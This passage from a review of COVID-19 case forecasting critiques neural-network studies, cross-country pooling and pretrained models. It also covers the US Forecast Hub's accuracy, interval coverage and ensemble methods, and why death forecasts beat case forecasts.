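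The researchers smoothed the counts with a seven-day average and dropped every example that contained a week with no new cases, because such weeks often meant missing reports. The Johns Hopkins file showed no cases in 23 Utah counties from April 2020 to July 2021, although three of them have more than 100,000 people. But in small counties many of the zeros must have been real, so dropping them left the network with no examples of a local outbreak dying out.

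The team trained the network to minimize squared errors in 15 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest error on the training data. Choosing the version this way gives little protection against overfitting, which a check on held-out weeks would have caught. They did reduce the effect of chance by training ten networks from different random starting points and taking the median of their forecasts.

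### Seventeen weeks against the Hub's models

The test ran from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021 and covered the winter rise, the January peak and most of the decline. Lucas and colleagues retrained the model for each forecast date and compared its forecasts with those from the Hub. The table gives the mean absolute error in weekly cases per county.

| Forecast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
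|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 91.1 | 139.6 | 180.1 | 214.6 |
| Hub ensemble | 78.8 | 121.9 | 155.4 | 183.3 |
| COVID-LSTM | 87.3 | 111.0 | 121.5 | 133.2 |
| Facebook's model | 98.3 | 157.0 | 192.1 | 213.1 |
| Carnegie Mellon's linear model (199 counties only) | 810.9 | 1,235.1 | 1,531.4 | 1,706.2 |

At one week, COVID-LSTM beat a forecast of no change by only 4%, while the ensemble beat it by 14%. The ensemble's advantage stayed between 13% and 15% at the other horizons, but COVID-LSTM's grew to 20% at two weeks, 33% at three and 38% at four.

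Facebook's model performed worse than the naive baseline when forecasting one, two and three weeks ahead, and less than 1% better at four weeks. It had ranked first among county models in its developers' own retrospective test.

The Carnegie Mellon errors look terrible only because the group forecast 199 counties, evidently large ones with many more cases. Percentage errors for the 50 most populous counties are a much fairer comparison:

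| Forecast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 23.3% | 37.6% | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| Hub ensemble | 19.7% | 32.3% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| COVID-LSTM | 22.1% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Facebook's model | 21.9% | 42.4% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| Carnegie Mellon's linear model | 24.3% | 38.0% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On this measure, the linear model did about as well as the baseline at one and two weeks and slightly better at three and four. COVID-LSTM did clearly better than it from two weeks on. A model from Google and Harvard, which uses machine learning to set the rates in an epidemic model, did worse than the baseline at every horizon in both comparisons.

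The accuracy of COVID-LSTM's one-week forecasts depended on how much history it used. With six earlier weeks instead of nine, its error was 94.2, worse than the baseline. Lucas and colleagues chose nine by cross-validation on earlier data, not by selecting the best final result, and ten would have scored slightly better. Even so, a 4% advantage that depends on such a choice is fragile. Adding eight facts about each county, including population density, median income and the share of residents over 65, raised the error slightly, from 87.3 to 88.1.

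Smoothing probably contributed to the weak one-week result, because the team trained the network on seven-day averages and scored it on raw counts. Its one-week error falls to 62.6 when it is scored on smoothed counts. Lucas and colleagues suggest that this test is fairer, since holiday reporting causes errors that shouldn't count against any model. But they rescored only their own model, and the baseline and the ensemble might have improved as well.

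### Vintage data and the claim to be first

COVID-LSTM almost certainly did not use vintage data. Lucas and colleagues describe a download of the Johns Hopkins file covering 1 April 2020 to 20 February 2021 but don't mention retrieving the data as of each forecast date. They tested the model on later weeks held back from training, but the past counts would have included any corrections made before the download, which the Hub teams didn't have when they made their forecasts.

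McDonald and colleagues found that using finalized data made their models look up to 10% better. A similar effect here could account for all of COVID-LSTM's 9% lead over the ensemble at two weeks, but not all of its 22% lead at three weeks or its 27% lead at four. But the effect may have been larger here, because county counts are noisier than the regional rates McDonald and colleagues used.

COVID-LSTM's errors also grew surprisingly little at longer horizons, rising by only 53% between one and four weeks ahead, while those of the baseline and the ensemble more than doubled. The model must have predicted much of the January decline, although its training data included few completed waves. It may have learned to predict declines from the counties that peaked in the summer. Accidental use of later data would produce the same pattern, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the team published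 its code and results for others to check.

Lucas and colleagues call COVID-LSTM the first model to beat the ensemble on average at any horizon. To show that no earlier model had done so, they cite the Hub's evaluation of death forecasts, which can't settle the question for cases. In a study from the same year, the Delphi team's plain autoregression also beat the ensemble at shorter horizons for state-level cases. The COVID-LSTM study supports the narrower claim that, in one winter wave, a retrospectively designed network had a lower error than the ensemble at two to four weeks and a higher one at one week.

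There is less evidence on the network's uncertainty estimates. A second version produces the Hub's seven quantiles, and in the paper's charts of one-week forecasts for six counties, most outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals. Lucas and colleagues report neither coverage nor a WIS. They attribute the misses, such as a 40% drop in Los Angeles in mid-January, mainly to noise in the reported data. That may be true, but the intervals were for reported cases, so they should have allowed for reporting noise.

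### Google's graph network

COVID-LSTM condenses the rest of the country into one index before training, whereas a graph network takes the connections between counties as input. Kapoor, Ben and colleagues (2020), in *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, built one at Google Research from the movements of smartphone users who had turned on location history. Each node in their graph is one county on one day. Spatial links join counties that people travel between, weighted by the flow of travellers relative to movement inside the county. Temporal links join each county to its own previous seven days.

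The network first summarizes each county's recent cases, deaths and movement in a list of numbers, $H_0$. It then mixes the summaries of connected counties:

$$H_{l+1} = \big[\,\sigma(\hat A\,H_l\,W_l)\;,\;H_0\,\big]$$

The table $\hat A$ holds the strengths of the links, $W_l$ holds the weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The square brackets mean that the network places the mixed summary and the original side by side.

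Suppose each summary is a single number, the recent growth in cases, which is 10% in King County, Washington, and 40% and 20% in neighbouring Snohomish and Pierce. If the link strengths are 0.80 for King County itself, 0.15 for Snohomish and 0.05 for Pierce, the mixed value is 8 + 6 + 1 = 15%. The network keeps both the 15% and the original 10%, so it can still use the county's own history separately. Repeating the step adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. Google's network did this twice, each time with the 32 strongest links, and a last layer turned the result into a forecast.

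A graph network avoids the main problem of a large vector autoregression, which needs a separate weight for every pair of counties. It takes the connection strengths in $\hat A$ from travel data and uses the same weights $W_l$ for all counties, so adding counties doesn't add parameters to estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues trained the network on March and April 2020 and tested it on May, predicting new cases one day ahead in the 20 most populous counties. They used counts from *The New York Times* and don't mention using vintage versions. The table shows the typical difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome. Seq2Seq uses one recurrent network to encode the past and another to produce the forecast. ARIMA is an autoregression on changes in a series that also uses its own recent errors.

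| Forecast | Log error on total cases | Log error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| No new cases | 0.0226 | 4.788 |
| Same number of new cases as the day before | 0.0127 | 0.970 |
| ARIMA, without movement data | 0.0124 | 0.922 |
| LSTM, with movement data | 0.0121 | 0.916 |
| Seq2Seq, with movement data | 0.0116 | 0.863 |
| Graph network | 0.0109 | 0.798 |

The graph network came first in both columns. Its error on totals was 6% lower than the next best model's and 14% lower than that of repeating the previous day's change. The paper's abstract reports the 6% figure.

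### Why cumulative counts flatter every model

A forecast can have a small error in a county's total and a large error in its new cases, because nearly all of the total is already known on the day of the forecast. The graph network's average error of 0.0109 means its forecast totals were off by about 1%. If a county has 50,000 cases and will report 500 more tomorrow, a forecast of 1,000 new cases gives a total of 51,000 instead of 50,500. The log error is 0.0099, lower than the graph network's average, even though the forecast of new cases was twice the actual number. Predicting no new cases gives an error of 0.0100. If the county already had 500,000 cases, both errors would shrink to about 0.001, although the forecasts of new cases would be no better.

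On new cases, the same two forecasts have log errors of 0.69 and 6.2, which reflect how bad they are much better. The graph network's log error of 0.798 means its forecasts of new cases were typically off by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 2.6 for repeating the previous day's number.

Correlation with total case counts is even more misleading. The forecast of "no new cases" had the highest correlation, 0.9981, just above the graph network's 0.9980. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a high correlation on totals is trivial, so they report results for new cases. For new cases, the graph network's correlation was only 0.22, below Seq2Seq's 0.28.

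Even the improvement on new cases counts for less than it seems, because the study's baseline repeats the previous day's count and, like that of Toutiaee and colleagues, ignores the weekly reporting cycle. The study has no baseline that repeats the count from the same weekday a week earlier.

The graph's contribution is also unclear, because every version of the graph network used travel data. Adding movement data to the other models helped the LSTM a little, helped Seq2Seq on totals but not on new cases, and made ARIMA worse on both. For counties, Wang and colleagues at the University of Virginia found that simple recurrent networks can do better than graph networks. Their forecasts extended up to four weeks ahead, which is closer to what officials need than a next-day forecast.

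### Too few waves to learn from

To learn how waves grow and end, a neural network needs many waves, and it doesn't matter much whether each contains ten thousand infections or ten million. By October 2020 most American counties had been through one or two. When thousands of counties rise and fall together in one national surge, they provide far fewer independent examples than there are counties. Lucas and colleagues argue that a shortage of data held back machine learning in earlier outbreaks but was no longer an issue for Covid-19, with millions of reported infections, but the number of infections is the wrong measure of how much data a network has for learning about waves.

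The waves also differed. New variants spread faster, and vaccines and earlier infections changed how many people could catch the virus. Testing changed too, and a network trained on a wave inflated by extra testing may forecast equally fast growth in the next one. The relationship between cases and other inputs also changed. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that movement data made ARIMA's forecasts worse because the early link between movement and cases broke down in late May, when people began to move around more.

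Fong and Yeung (2023), in *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation*, point out that German case counts climbed exceptionally high in November 2021, and that a model trained only on the country's own past would have had difficulty predicting counts higher than any in its training data. They also describe a problem with validation, the practice of holding back some data to decide when to stop training. Holding back the latest weeks removes the most relevant data from training, while holding back random earlier weeks means checking the model against a period when the epidemic may have behaved differently. Networks that differed only in their random starting points gave such varied results that Fong and Yeung had to combine ten of them.

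Training on older data can even make forecasts less accurate. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ARIMA with two machine-learning methods that are not neural networks, random forest and XGBoost. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost adds up trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. The data were 190 weekly counts of confirmed cases in Ontario, from January 2020 to October 2023. For a two-week forecast at the end of the series, ARIMA and XGBoost were both more accurate when trained only on data since March 2022 than when earlier years were included. Including the older data reduced XGBoost's accuracy most. The size of the effect means little because this is a single forecast period, but the result is consistent with the earlier epidemic being a poor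 guide to the later one.

ARIMA adapted faster after the trend in cases changed direction, while the tree methods' errors grew more slowly as the horizon lengthened from one to six weeks. COVID-LSTM similarly had little advantage at one week and much more at four. Zou and colleagues combined the three models in a weighted average, which had the lowest error at every horizon. They chose the weights to minimize past forecast errors and don't make clear whether they tested those weights on different forecasts. If they didn't, the average would probably have had the lowest error even if it were no better at forecasting new data.

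The Ontario study has no naive baseline, so it doesn't directly show whether any of these models beat a forecast of "no change". It also reports errors rescaled within each period, so readers can't see how large they were. The team downloaded the counts in 2024 and doesn't mention using the versions available at the time of each forecast, so the models presumably used corrected figures throughout.

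### Pooling places and countries

When one place has had too few waves to train a model well, modelers can add data from other places. The Delphi team's shared weights and COVID-LSTM's single network for all counties both do this. Wang and colleagues instead trained one network for each group of similar counties, grouping them by state or by the shape of their case curves. Forecasts for a county that the epidemic reached late could then draw on data from counties on a similar path.

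In Fong and Yeung's network, a recurrent layer first summarizes each state's history. A transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to each other, then updates each state's summary using those of all the other states. Fong and Yeung also generated artificial epidemics from equations for infection, recovery and death, so that the network could learn from plausible waves that had not happened. They submitted forecasts to the American and German hubs and report some of the best state-level results on both, although the American forecasts were for deaths and only the German ones were for cases.

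Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, directly measured the benefit of pooling. They used two weeks of history to forecast daily cases in Cyprus for the next seven days. They trained XGBoost and a transformer either on Cyprus alone or on a pool of European countries, and tested the models on three periods. The table shows the average percentage error for the seven-day total.

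| Forecast | Rest of the largest wave and the last one | A period without waves | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest day's count repeated | 24.3 | 20.1 | 25.1 |
| Last week's total repeated | 31.6 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| ARIMA | 23.8 | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| XGBoost, Cyprus only | 21.4 | 15.2 | 15.7 |
| XGBoost, all countries | 18.7 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Transformer, Cyprus only | 24.3 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
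| Transformer, all countries | 18.6 | 13.5 | 13.8 |

Pooling data from all countries reduced the error in every case, by 12% to 22% for XGBoost and 15% to 27% for the transformer. When trained on Cyprus alone, the transformer did no better than the best naive forecast in the first two periods. When trained on all countries, it beat every simple method in all three periods, but it did not beat XGBoost in the quiet period. The transformer's error also varied a lot between training runs, but pooling reduced its standard deviation in the first period from 7.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

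In the first period, the transformer did at least as well with data from countries whose cases had moved differently from Cyprus's as with data from countries whose cases had moved in step. This is possibly because a country on a different schedule provides examples of waves that Cyprus has not had yet, while a country in step mostly repeats what the Cypriot data already contain. Komodromos and colleagues similarly suggest that the waves may share a shape even when they come at different times.

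These are the best results for machine learning against simple baselines in this group of studies, but they are for one small country, one week ahead, and use data the team retrieved afterwards. The international figures date from July 2024. Where a country had not reported every day, the team spread each reported total evenly over the days it covered. If a country reported once a week, its Tuesday value would then contain information about cases from later that week, which no forecaster could have had on Tuesday. The paper doesn't report how many days of Cypriot data this affected, and the naive forecasts would also have benefited.

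### Pretrained models

The most recent approach extends pooling well beyond Covid-19 data. A pretrained or "foundation" time-series model learns from a very large collection of series before being applied to an epidemic. It can then forecast a new series with little or no extra training.

*EpiCastBench* (2026) compares pretrained models with conventional ones and a naive baseline on varied epidemic datasets, including Covid-19 in Belgium. The pretrained models were accurate and consistent across the datasets. Conventional models were about as accurate at short horizons but less accurate at longer ones. The naive baseline had the highest median error at every horizon. The pretrained models' advantage was less consistent for short series made up mostly of zeros, and many small counties have series like these.

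Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, also report that five pretrained models made accurate short-term forecasts for diseases including influenza, dengue and chickenpox. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) presents evidence that pre-training makes epidemic forecasts more accurate, and that the improvement grows with the amount of data. In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a model entirely on simulated epidemics so that it could forecast new outbreaks with little real data.

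Testing these models on Covid-19 raises a problem that the earlier networks didn't have. Case counts have been public since 2020, so a model pretrained years later may have learned from the same weeks it is tested on, or from the same wave in a neighbouring country. Simulated training data avoid this problem, but not the problem of later corrections to the counts. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) object in *SpatialEpiBench* that researchers often test models that link regions by splitting a finished series into an earlier part for training and a later part for testing, which does not reflect real-time forecasting. Google's graph-network study and the Cyprus study both used such splits. Lucas and colleagues instead retrained COVID-LSTM for each forecast date, which is closer to real use, but apparently on counts that already included later corrections.

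## The US Forecast Hub's record on cases

Most of the neural-network studies of US counties made their forecasts after the outcomes were known, probably using corrected counts. Teams at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to submit theirs beforehand, so its archive is better evidence of how case forecasts performed in real use. Lopez and colleagues used it for the main evaluation of American case forecasts. Many of these researchers belonged to the forecasting teams, the Hub or the CDC, so they were partly evaluating their own work, but the results were unfavourable.

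### Which forecasts counted

From 28 July 2020 to 21 December 2021, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million case forecasts. One forecast here means a set of quantiles for one place, submission date and horizon. Lopez and colleagues kept a team's forecasts if the team had

- given all seven quantiles at each of the four weekly horizons
- covered at least 50 states and territories, or at least 75% of counties
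- submitted in at least half of the weeks.

This left 26 models from 24 teams, with 9.7 million forecasts. Of these, 97% were for counties, although the abstract calls them state-level forecasts. The state results come from about 280,000 forecasts and the national results from about 5,100. There is less evidence than even these numbers suggest, because all the forecasts cover the same 73 weeks. Those weeks contain some regional rises in the summer of 2020, one winter surge, the Delta wave and the start of Omicron.

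The rules excluded teams that missed weeks or places, regardless of accuracy. But teams that forecast badly had more reason to stop submitting, so the remaining teams may have been better than average.

Health departments later revised 17% of the weekly state counts. When Lopez and colleagues left those weeks out of their statistical analysis, the results were essentially unchanged.

### How many teams beat "no change"

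Seven of 22 teams beat the naive baseline on relative WIS for states and territories, and 11 did so nationally. Yet Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that "most" case forecasts outperformed the baseline, and in their discussion that "few" teams did.

The abstract's "most" is wrong for states, where only about a third of the teams succeeded. Nationally, about half did. The paper lists 22 qualifying forecasters at the national level, apparently including the baseline, so the 11 that succeeded may be a slim majority of the other 21. "Most" could also refer to individual forecasts instead of teams, but the paper doesn't report how many of those succeeded. In a separate statistical model that adjusted for forecast horizon and the number of cases, the Hub's ensemble and six teams scored better than the baseline, and eight teams scored worse.

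Two other analyses of the Hub's forecasts are at least as discouraging. Reich (2021), in *How to Forecast a Pandemic*, a lecture by the Hub's leader, reported that only three of 24 case models beat the baseline at three and four weeks ahead in the six months to September 2021. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of 51 models did worse at four weeks than a forecast of no change. About one-third also did worse than a forecast that continued the recent trend in a straight line, so the straight line must have been a worse forecast than no change.

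Chharia and colleagues scored only the central forecasts, by percentage error, so their results show that the baseline's success wasn't due only to its wide intervals. In *Researchers built dozens of COVID-19 forecasting models*, a summary of the study, Chharia and Glorioso (2024) report a typical error of just under 25% for one week ahead and about 50% for four weeks ahead.

### The six that won at both levels

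Six forecasters beat the baseline both nationally and for states. The last column of the table shows how Chharia and colleagues classified them.

| Forecaster | Method | Category |
|---|---|---|
| LNQ-ens1 | Two decision-tree models and a neural network, weighted by hand | Ensemble |
| The Hub's median ensemble | The median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile | Ensemble |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | An epidemic model fitted by fast linear regressions, with a random forest for the uncertainty | Ensemble |
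| LANL-GrowthRate | One statistical model of how infections change and another of how they turn into reported cases | Other |
| Microsoft-DeepSTIA | A neural network that links regions, combined with an epidemic model | Epidemiological |
| CU-select | An epidemic model of connected counties, run under the scenario its team found most plausible | Epidemiological |

LNQ-ens1 outperformed all the other models by most measures. It combined three models, two of them decision-tree models built with LightGBM, which works much like XGBoost. Each week its team, LockNQuay, chose the three models' weights by hand, based on how they had done the week before.

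But LNQ-ens1 submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The relative WIS partly adjusts for missing forecasts, but it can't show how LNQ-ens1 would have done in the Delta and Omicron waves, when many other forecasters failed.

The Hub's ensemble was the best forecaster that ran for the whole period. Only the ensemble and LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory in the comparison. The Hub first averaged the submitted quantiles, but on 28 July 2020 it switched to the median, which is less sensitive to outliers. For example, if five teams gave 1,200, 1,300, 1,500, 1,600 and, because of a software error, 50,000 as their 0.975 quantile, the mean would be 11,120 and the median 1,500.

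DeepSTIA, a neural network from Microsoft, beat the baseline in real time, as did LANL-GrowthRate, a fairly simple statistical model from Los Alamos National Laboratory. DeepSTIA assumed that current public-health measures would stay in place throughout the forecast period. LANL-GrowthRate, however, did worse than the baseline in smaller counties.

### Why no family of models can claim victory

The Hub's record can't show whether neural networks, autoregressions or epidemic models are best, because its teams differed in much more than the type of model. They used different data, made different assumptions about people's behaviour and corrected odd counts differently, and some changed their methods over time. If DeepSTIA beats a simpler model, the reason could be its neural network, its data or the care its team took each week.

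Lopez and colleagues say they can't identify the cause even for LNQ-ens1. It could be one of the three component models, a particular dataset, the weighting by hand or something else. Several other ensembles did worse, so combining models isn't enough to explain it. The teams often described their methods only briefly. To find the cause, researchers would have to remove one part of a model at a time and rerun it on the same data, which the Hub did not ask teams to do.

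Many of the best forecasters fit more than one model family. Chharia and colleagues count DeepSTIA as epidemiological, though it is also a neural network. They count LNQ-ens1 as an ensemble, though all three of its parts are machine-learning models, and they list the Hub's naive baseline as an ensemble too. They conclude that no approach was better than the others, but they could hardly have found a difference with categories like these. The average error of their "hybrid" models was 1,421% in one wave, compared with 25% in the first. A few absurd forecasts probably caused the larger figure, which makes it a poor measure of hybrid models in general.

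### Intervals that missed too often

Most teams were badly overconfident. For some, the 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes. Only LNQ-ens1 had coverage of at least 90% for the nation, the states and the counties, but it stopped forecasting before the Delta and Omicron surges. Coverage, unlike the relative WIS, does not adjust for missing weeks.

The 50% intervals were no better. No team's contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. Even LNQ-ens1's were much too narrow, although its outer intervals were nearly right.

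In some weeks, the ensemble's coverage was much lower than its average over the whole period. With about 50 states, case counts in two or three should fall outside the 95% intervals in a typical week. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, counts in more than half of the states and territories fell outside them, even for forecasts one week ahead. Coverage dropped below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew.

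Combining the teams' forecasts by taking their median did not solve this problem. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that the ensemble's 95% intervals tended to be about as wide as a middling team's. Suppose three teams give intervals of 900–1,100, 1,000–1,200 and 1,500–1,700 cases. The medians of the lower and upper ends give an ensemble interval of 1,000–1,200, which is no wider than each team's even though the teams disagree by hundreds of cases. Pooling the three probability distributions would give a much wider interval, but it would be more vulnerable to a single absurd forecast.

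### Rises, peaks, falls and lows

Lopez and colleagues divided each state's epidemic into four phases using the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. A week counted as rising if this number was above 1 with at least 90% probability, and as falling if it was below 1 with at least that probability. Peaks were the weeks between a rise and a fall, and lows were those between a fall and a rise.

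Adjusted for the number of cases, most teams' scores were worst when cases were rising, next worst when they were falling, and better at peaks and in lows. Nearly all teams had their highest coverage in the lows. Forecasts were generally too low when cases were rising and too high when they were falling, the same lag as in the Delphi autoregression.

The baseline still outperformed most teams when cases were rising or falling, because its intervals were wider. If a state's cases have ever jumped by 5,000 in a week, the baseline's intervals allow for both a rise and a fall of that size. This helps in the next surge, but it makes the intervals too wide in quiet periods, when other forecasters can beat the baseline just by giving narrower ones.

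McDonald and colleagues' autoregressions comfortably beat the baseline when cases were rising. Their result is hard to compare with the Hub's, though, because their study covered a shorter period, used hospital regions instead of states and defined a rise differently.

Lopez and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly. They counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count, and a fall if the interval lay below it. Most forecasts did neither. Predictions of a rise were most common at peaks, when cases were about to stop rising, and second most common during rises. Teams often predicted falls correctly while cases were falling, but they also often predicted further falls when cases had already reached their low. This pattern would be expected if forecasters extended the recent trend.

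As with the Delphi forecasts, sorting weeks by what happened afterwards is somewhat unfair to forecasters. Reich and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't excuse failures that lasted several weeks and recurred in several waves. LNQ-ens1 and the Hub's ensemble did beat the baseline's average score in all four phases, so forecasters could do somewhat better than predicting "no change" even in the difficult weeks.

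### Longer horizons and smaller counties

Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble's 95% intervals contained around 90% of outcomes one week ahead, but fewer than 80% three and four weeks ahead. The ensemble's advantage over the baseline also shrank as the horizon grew.

In mid-January 2021, at the winter peak, the CDC's page *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) gave a range of 1.3 to 2.4 million new cases for the week ending 6 February. The ensemble predicted a stable or uncertain trend in every state and territory. Lopez and colleagues show that the national forecasts made that month missed a large decline, and that only the one-week-ahead interval contained the reported number of cases.

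Lopez and colleagues expected forecasts to be more accurate for small counties, since many of them reported few cases or none. They divided counties into five groups by population, from under about 8,900 people to over about 93,000. Relative to the baseline, most teams did worse in smaller counties than in larger ones, but three did better. LNQ-ens1 and the Hub's ensemble beat the baseline in every group.

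Chance probably explains much of the difficulty of forecasting cases in counties. If cases occurred independently, the weekly count in a county with 10 expected cases would typically differ from that number by about three, or 32%, while the count in a state with 10,000 expected cases would differ by about 100, or 1%. Real outbreaks are more irregular, because one person can infect many others at a single event. No model can predict such events from past counts, so a more sophisticated model has less room to improve on the baseline.

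### How case forecasting ended

The Hub first reduced how far ahead its official ensemble forecast cases, from the four weeks it had started with in July 2020 to two weeks on 6 September 2021 and one week on 27 September. It kept making the longer forecasts for research but no longer included them in its regular public reports.

Reich and colleagues describe the rule behind this decision as informal, and they chose it only after looking at the results. A forecast was reliable enough to publish unless its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. This is a lenient standard for intervals that should contain 95% of outcomes, but nearly all of the suspended forecasts failed it. Reich and colleagues also checked the relative WIS so that a forecast could not pass just by having very wide intervals.

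Forecasting cases even one week ahead was difficult when Omicron arrived. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021-12-28 weekly report* (2021) gave a 95% interval of 1.06 to 2.03 million cases for the week ending 1 January 2022. The upper end is almost twice the lower, even though more than a third of the week had passed when the report came out.

The CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021. Lopez and colleagues found that this set had the worst weighted interval score (WIS) of the whole period for the nation, states and counties. In most places, the reported numbers fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon. The researchers attribute the CDC's decision to stop posting case forecasts to repeated periods of low interval coverage during surges.

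The HHS notice *COVID-19 Forecasts* (26 January 2022) confirmed that the CDC would keep collecting case forecasts but would not summarize them until their performance had improved for a sustained period. It also warned against relying on the ensemble forecasts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths for decisions about rapid changes in trends.

CDC's archived page *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* instead dates the end of case forecasts to February 2022. The two dates probably refer to different events, since the last published forecast was from December and the CDC may have made the pause permanent in February.

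The COVID-19 Forecast Hub continued forecasting cases for another year after these two dates. According to its timeline, it stopped accepting case forecasts and building a case ensemble in the week of 20 February 2023. It stopped forecasting deaths in March 2023 and hospital admissions in May 2024.

By early 2023, the data were disappearing too. Columbia University's *Shutting down our COVID-19 data visualization and mapping tools* (2023) announced that the laboratory of Jeffrey Shaman, an infectious-disease modeler, would end its weekly case projections. The laboratory stopped because nobody was systematically collecting the data it needed anymore, not because it thought the pandemic was over. Its last projections ran from 6 March to 15 April 2023 and showed cases rising. Johns Hopkins also stopped collecting data that March. The CDC had already stopped publishing case forecasts because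 they were inaccurate, but the loss of data would have ended the forecasting anyway.

### Giving the best forecasters more weight

The Hub's ensemble gave every team an equal say, although some were clearly better than others. A "trained" ensemble gives more weight to teams with a good recent record. Ray and colleagues tested several versions while the Hub was running, and fitted them only to the data available at the time. Their main version took the ten teams with the lowest relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. If team $m$ has a relative WIS of $r_m$, its weight is

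$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

The computer chooses $\theta$ each week to give the best score on recent forecasts. At $\theta = 0$, all ten teams have equal weight. If there were only two teams, with scores of 0.8 and 1.2, a $\theta$ of 5 would give the better team 88% of the weight. The ensemble then takes a weighted median, the value at which the teams with equal or lower forecasts hold half the weight. If one team has well over half the weight, the ensemble's forecast is close to that team's own.

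Up to April 2021, trained ensembles beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then tested them on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. The trained versions were still better for deaths but much worse for cases, where the trained median's average WIS for state forecasts was about 2,400 higher than the plain median's. Because Ray and colleagues had chosen the methods before the test began, this is good evidence that the earlier success with cases was temporary. In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths.

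The trained ensemble for cases did well for months while LNQ-ens1 was contributing. When LNQ-ens1 left in June 2021, much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm, a model that treats the rate of transmission as constant for long periods. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only forecaster in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and its score was by far the best. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and a few weeks later its score was the worst. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, an epidemic model from Johns Hopkins that predicted the rise of Omicron and then forecast too many cases near the peak.

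Both times, the trained ensemble gave the successful model more weight just as it began to fail. Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed. By then the wave may have entered a phase that suits a different model. Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week, and found that they were of little use for predicting the next week's best weights.

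In a test on past forecasts, capping any one team's weight at 20% to 30% greatly improved the trained ensemble's case forecasts, mostly near peaks. The Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. Ray and colleagues chose the limit after seeing where the unlimited version had failed, so this improvement is weaker evidence than their test on new forecasts.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Forecasters did much better with deaths. The table shows Reich's figures for the six months to September 2021.

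| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Models that beat the baseline | 3 of 24 (3 and 4 weeks ahead) | 24 of 33 (4 weeks ahead) |
| Ensemble's relative WIS | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 72% | 94% |

The difference also holds over a longer period. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* covers April 2020 to October 2021 and reports a relative WIS of 0.61 for the ensemble, which is 39% better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Of the 28 models, 18 beat the baseline.

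The main reason is that reported cases give early warning of deaths, and nearly all the models in the mortality evaluation used them. If 100,000 people tested positive this week and 1% of people with reported cases usually die about three weeks later, a forecaster can expect roughly 1,000 deaths three weeks from now. The calculation fails if testing or treatment changes, but it can predict a change in the trend before it appears in the death counts. Case forecasters had only weaker signals, such as the indicators that McDonald and colleagues tried.

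This also explains why the horizon had opposite effects on forecasts of deaths and cases. For deaths, Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble's relative WIS improved from 0.67 at one week to 0.53 at four. Many of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already tested positive, so a model that uses case counts has information that the baseline lacks. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, found the same pattern early in the pandemic. No team beat a simple statistical benchmark for deaths one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks. By contrast, most of the people who will test positive in four weeks have not yet caught the virus, and their number depends on what people do in the meantime.

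Ray and colleagues observed that trained ensembles could often predict a change of direction in deaths because the models with the best records could, whereas the models with the best records for cases were often just extending recent trends. The Hub made a trained ensemble its official forecast for deaths in November 2021.

Even a simple model does well when it has an early signal. Carnegie Mellon's autoregression predicted deaths from past cases and deaths. In Reich's six-month comparison, it ranked second to the ensemble, with a relative WIS of 0.57. Lopez and colleagues point to French forecasts of hospital admissions, which were also accurate and generally used local case reports.

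Death forecasts had some of the same faults as case forecasts, but milder. The ensemble predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. During waves in some states, including North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes.

### Had forecasting failed?

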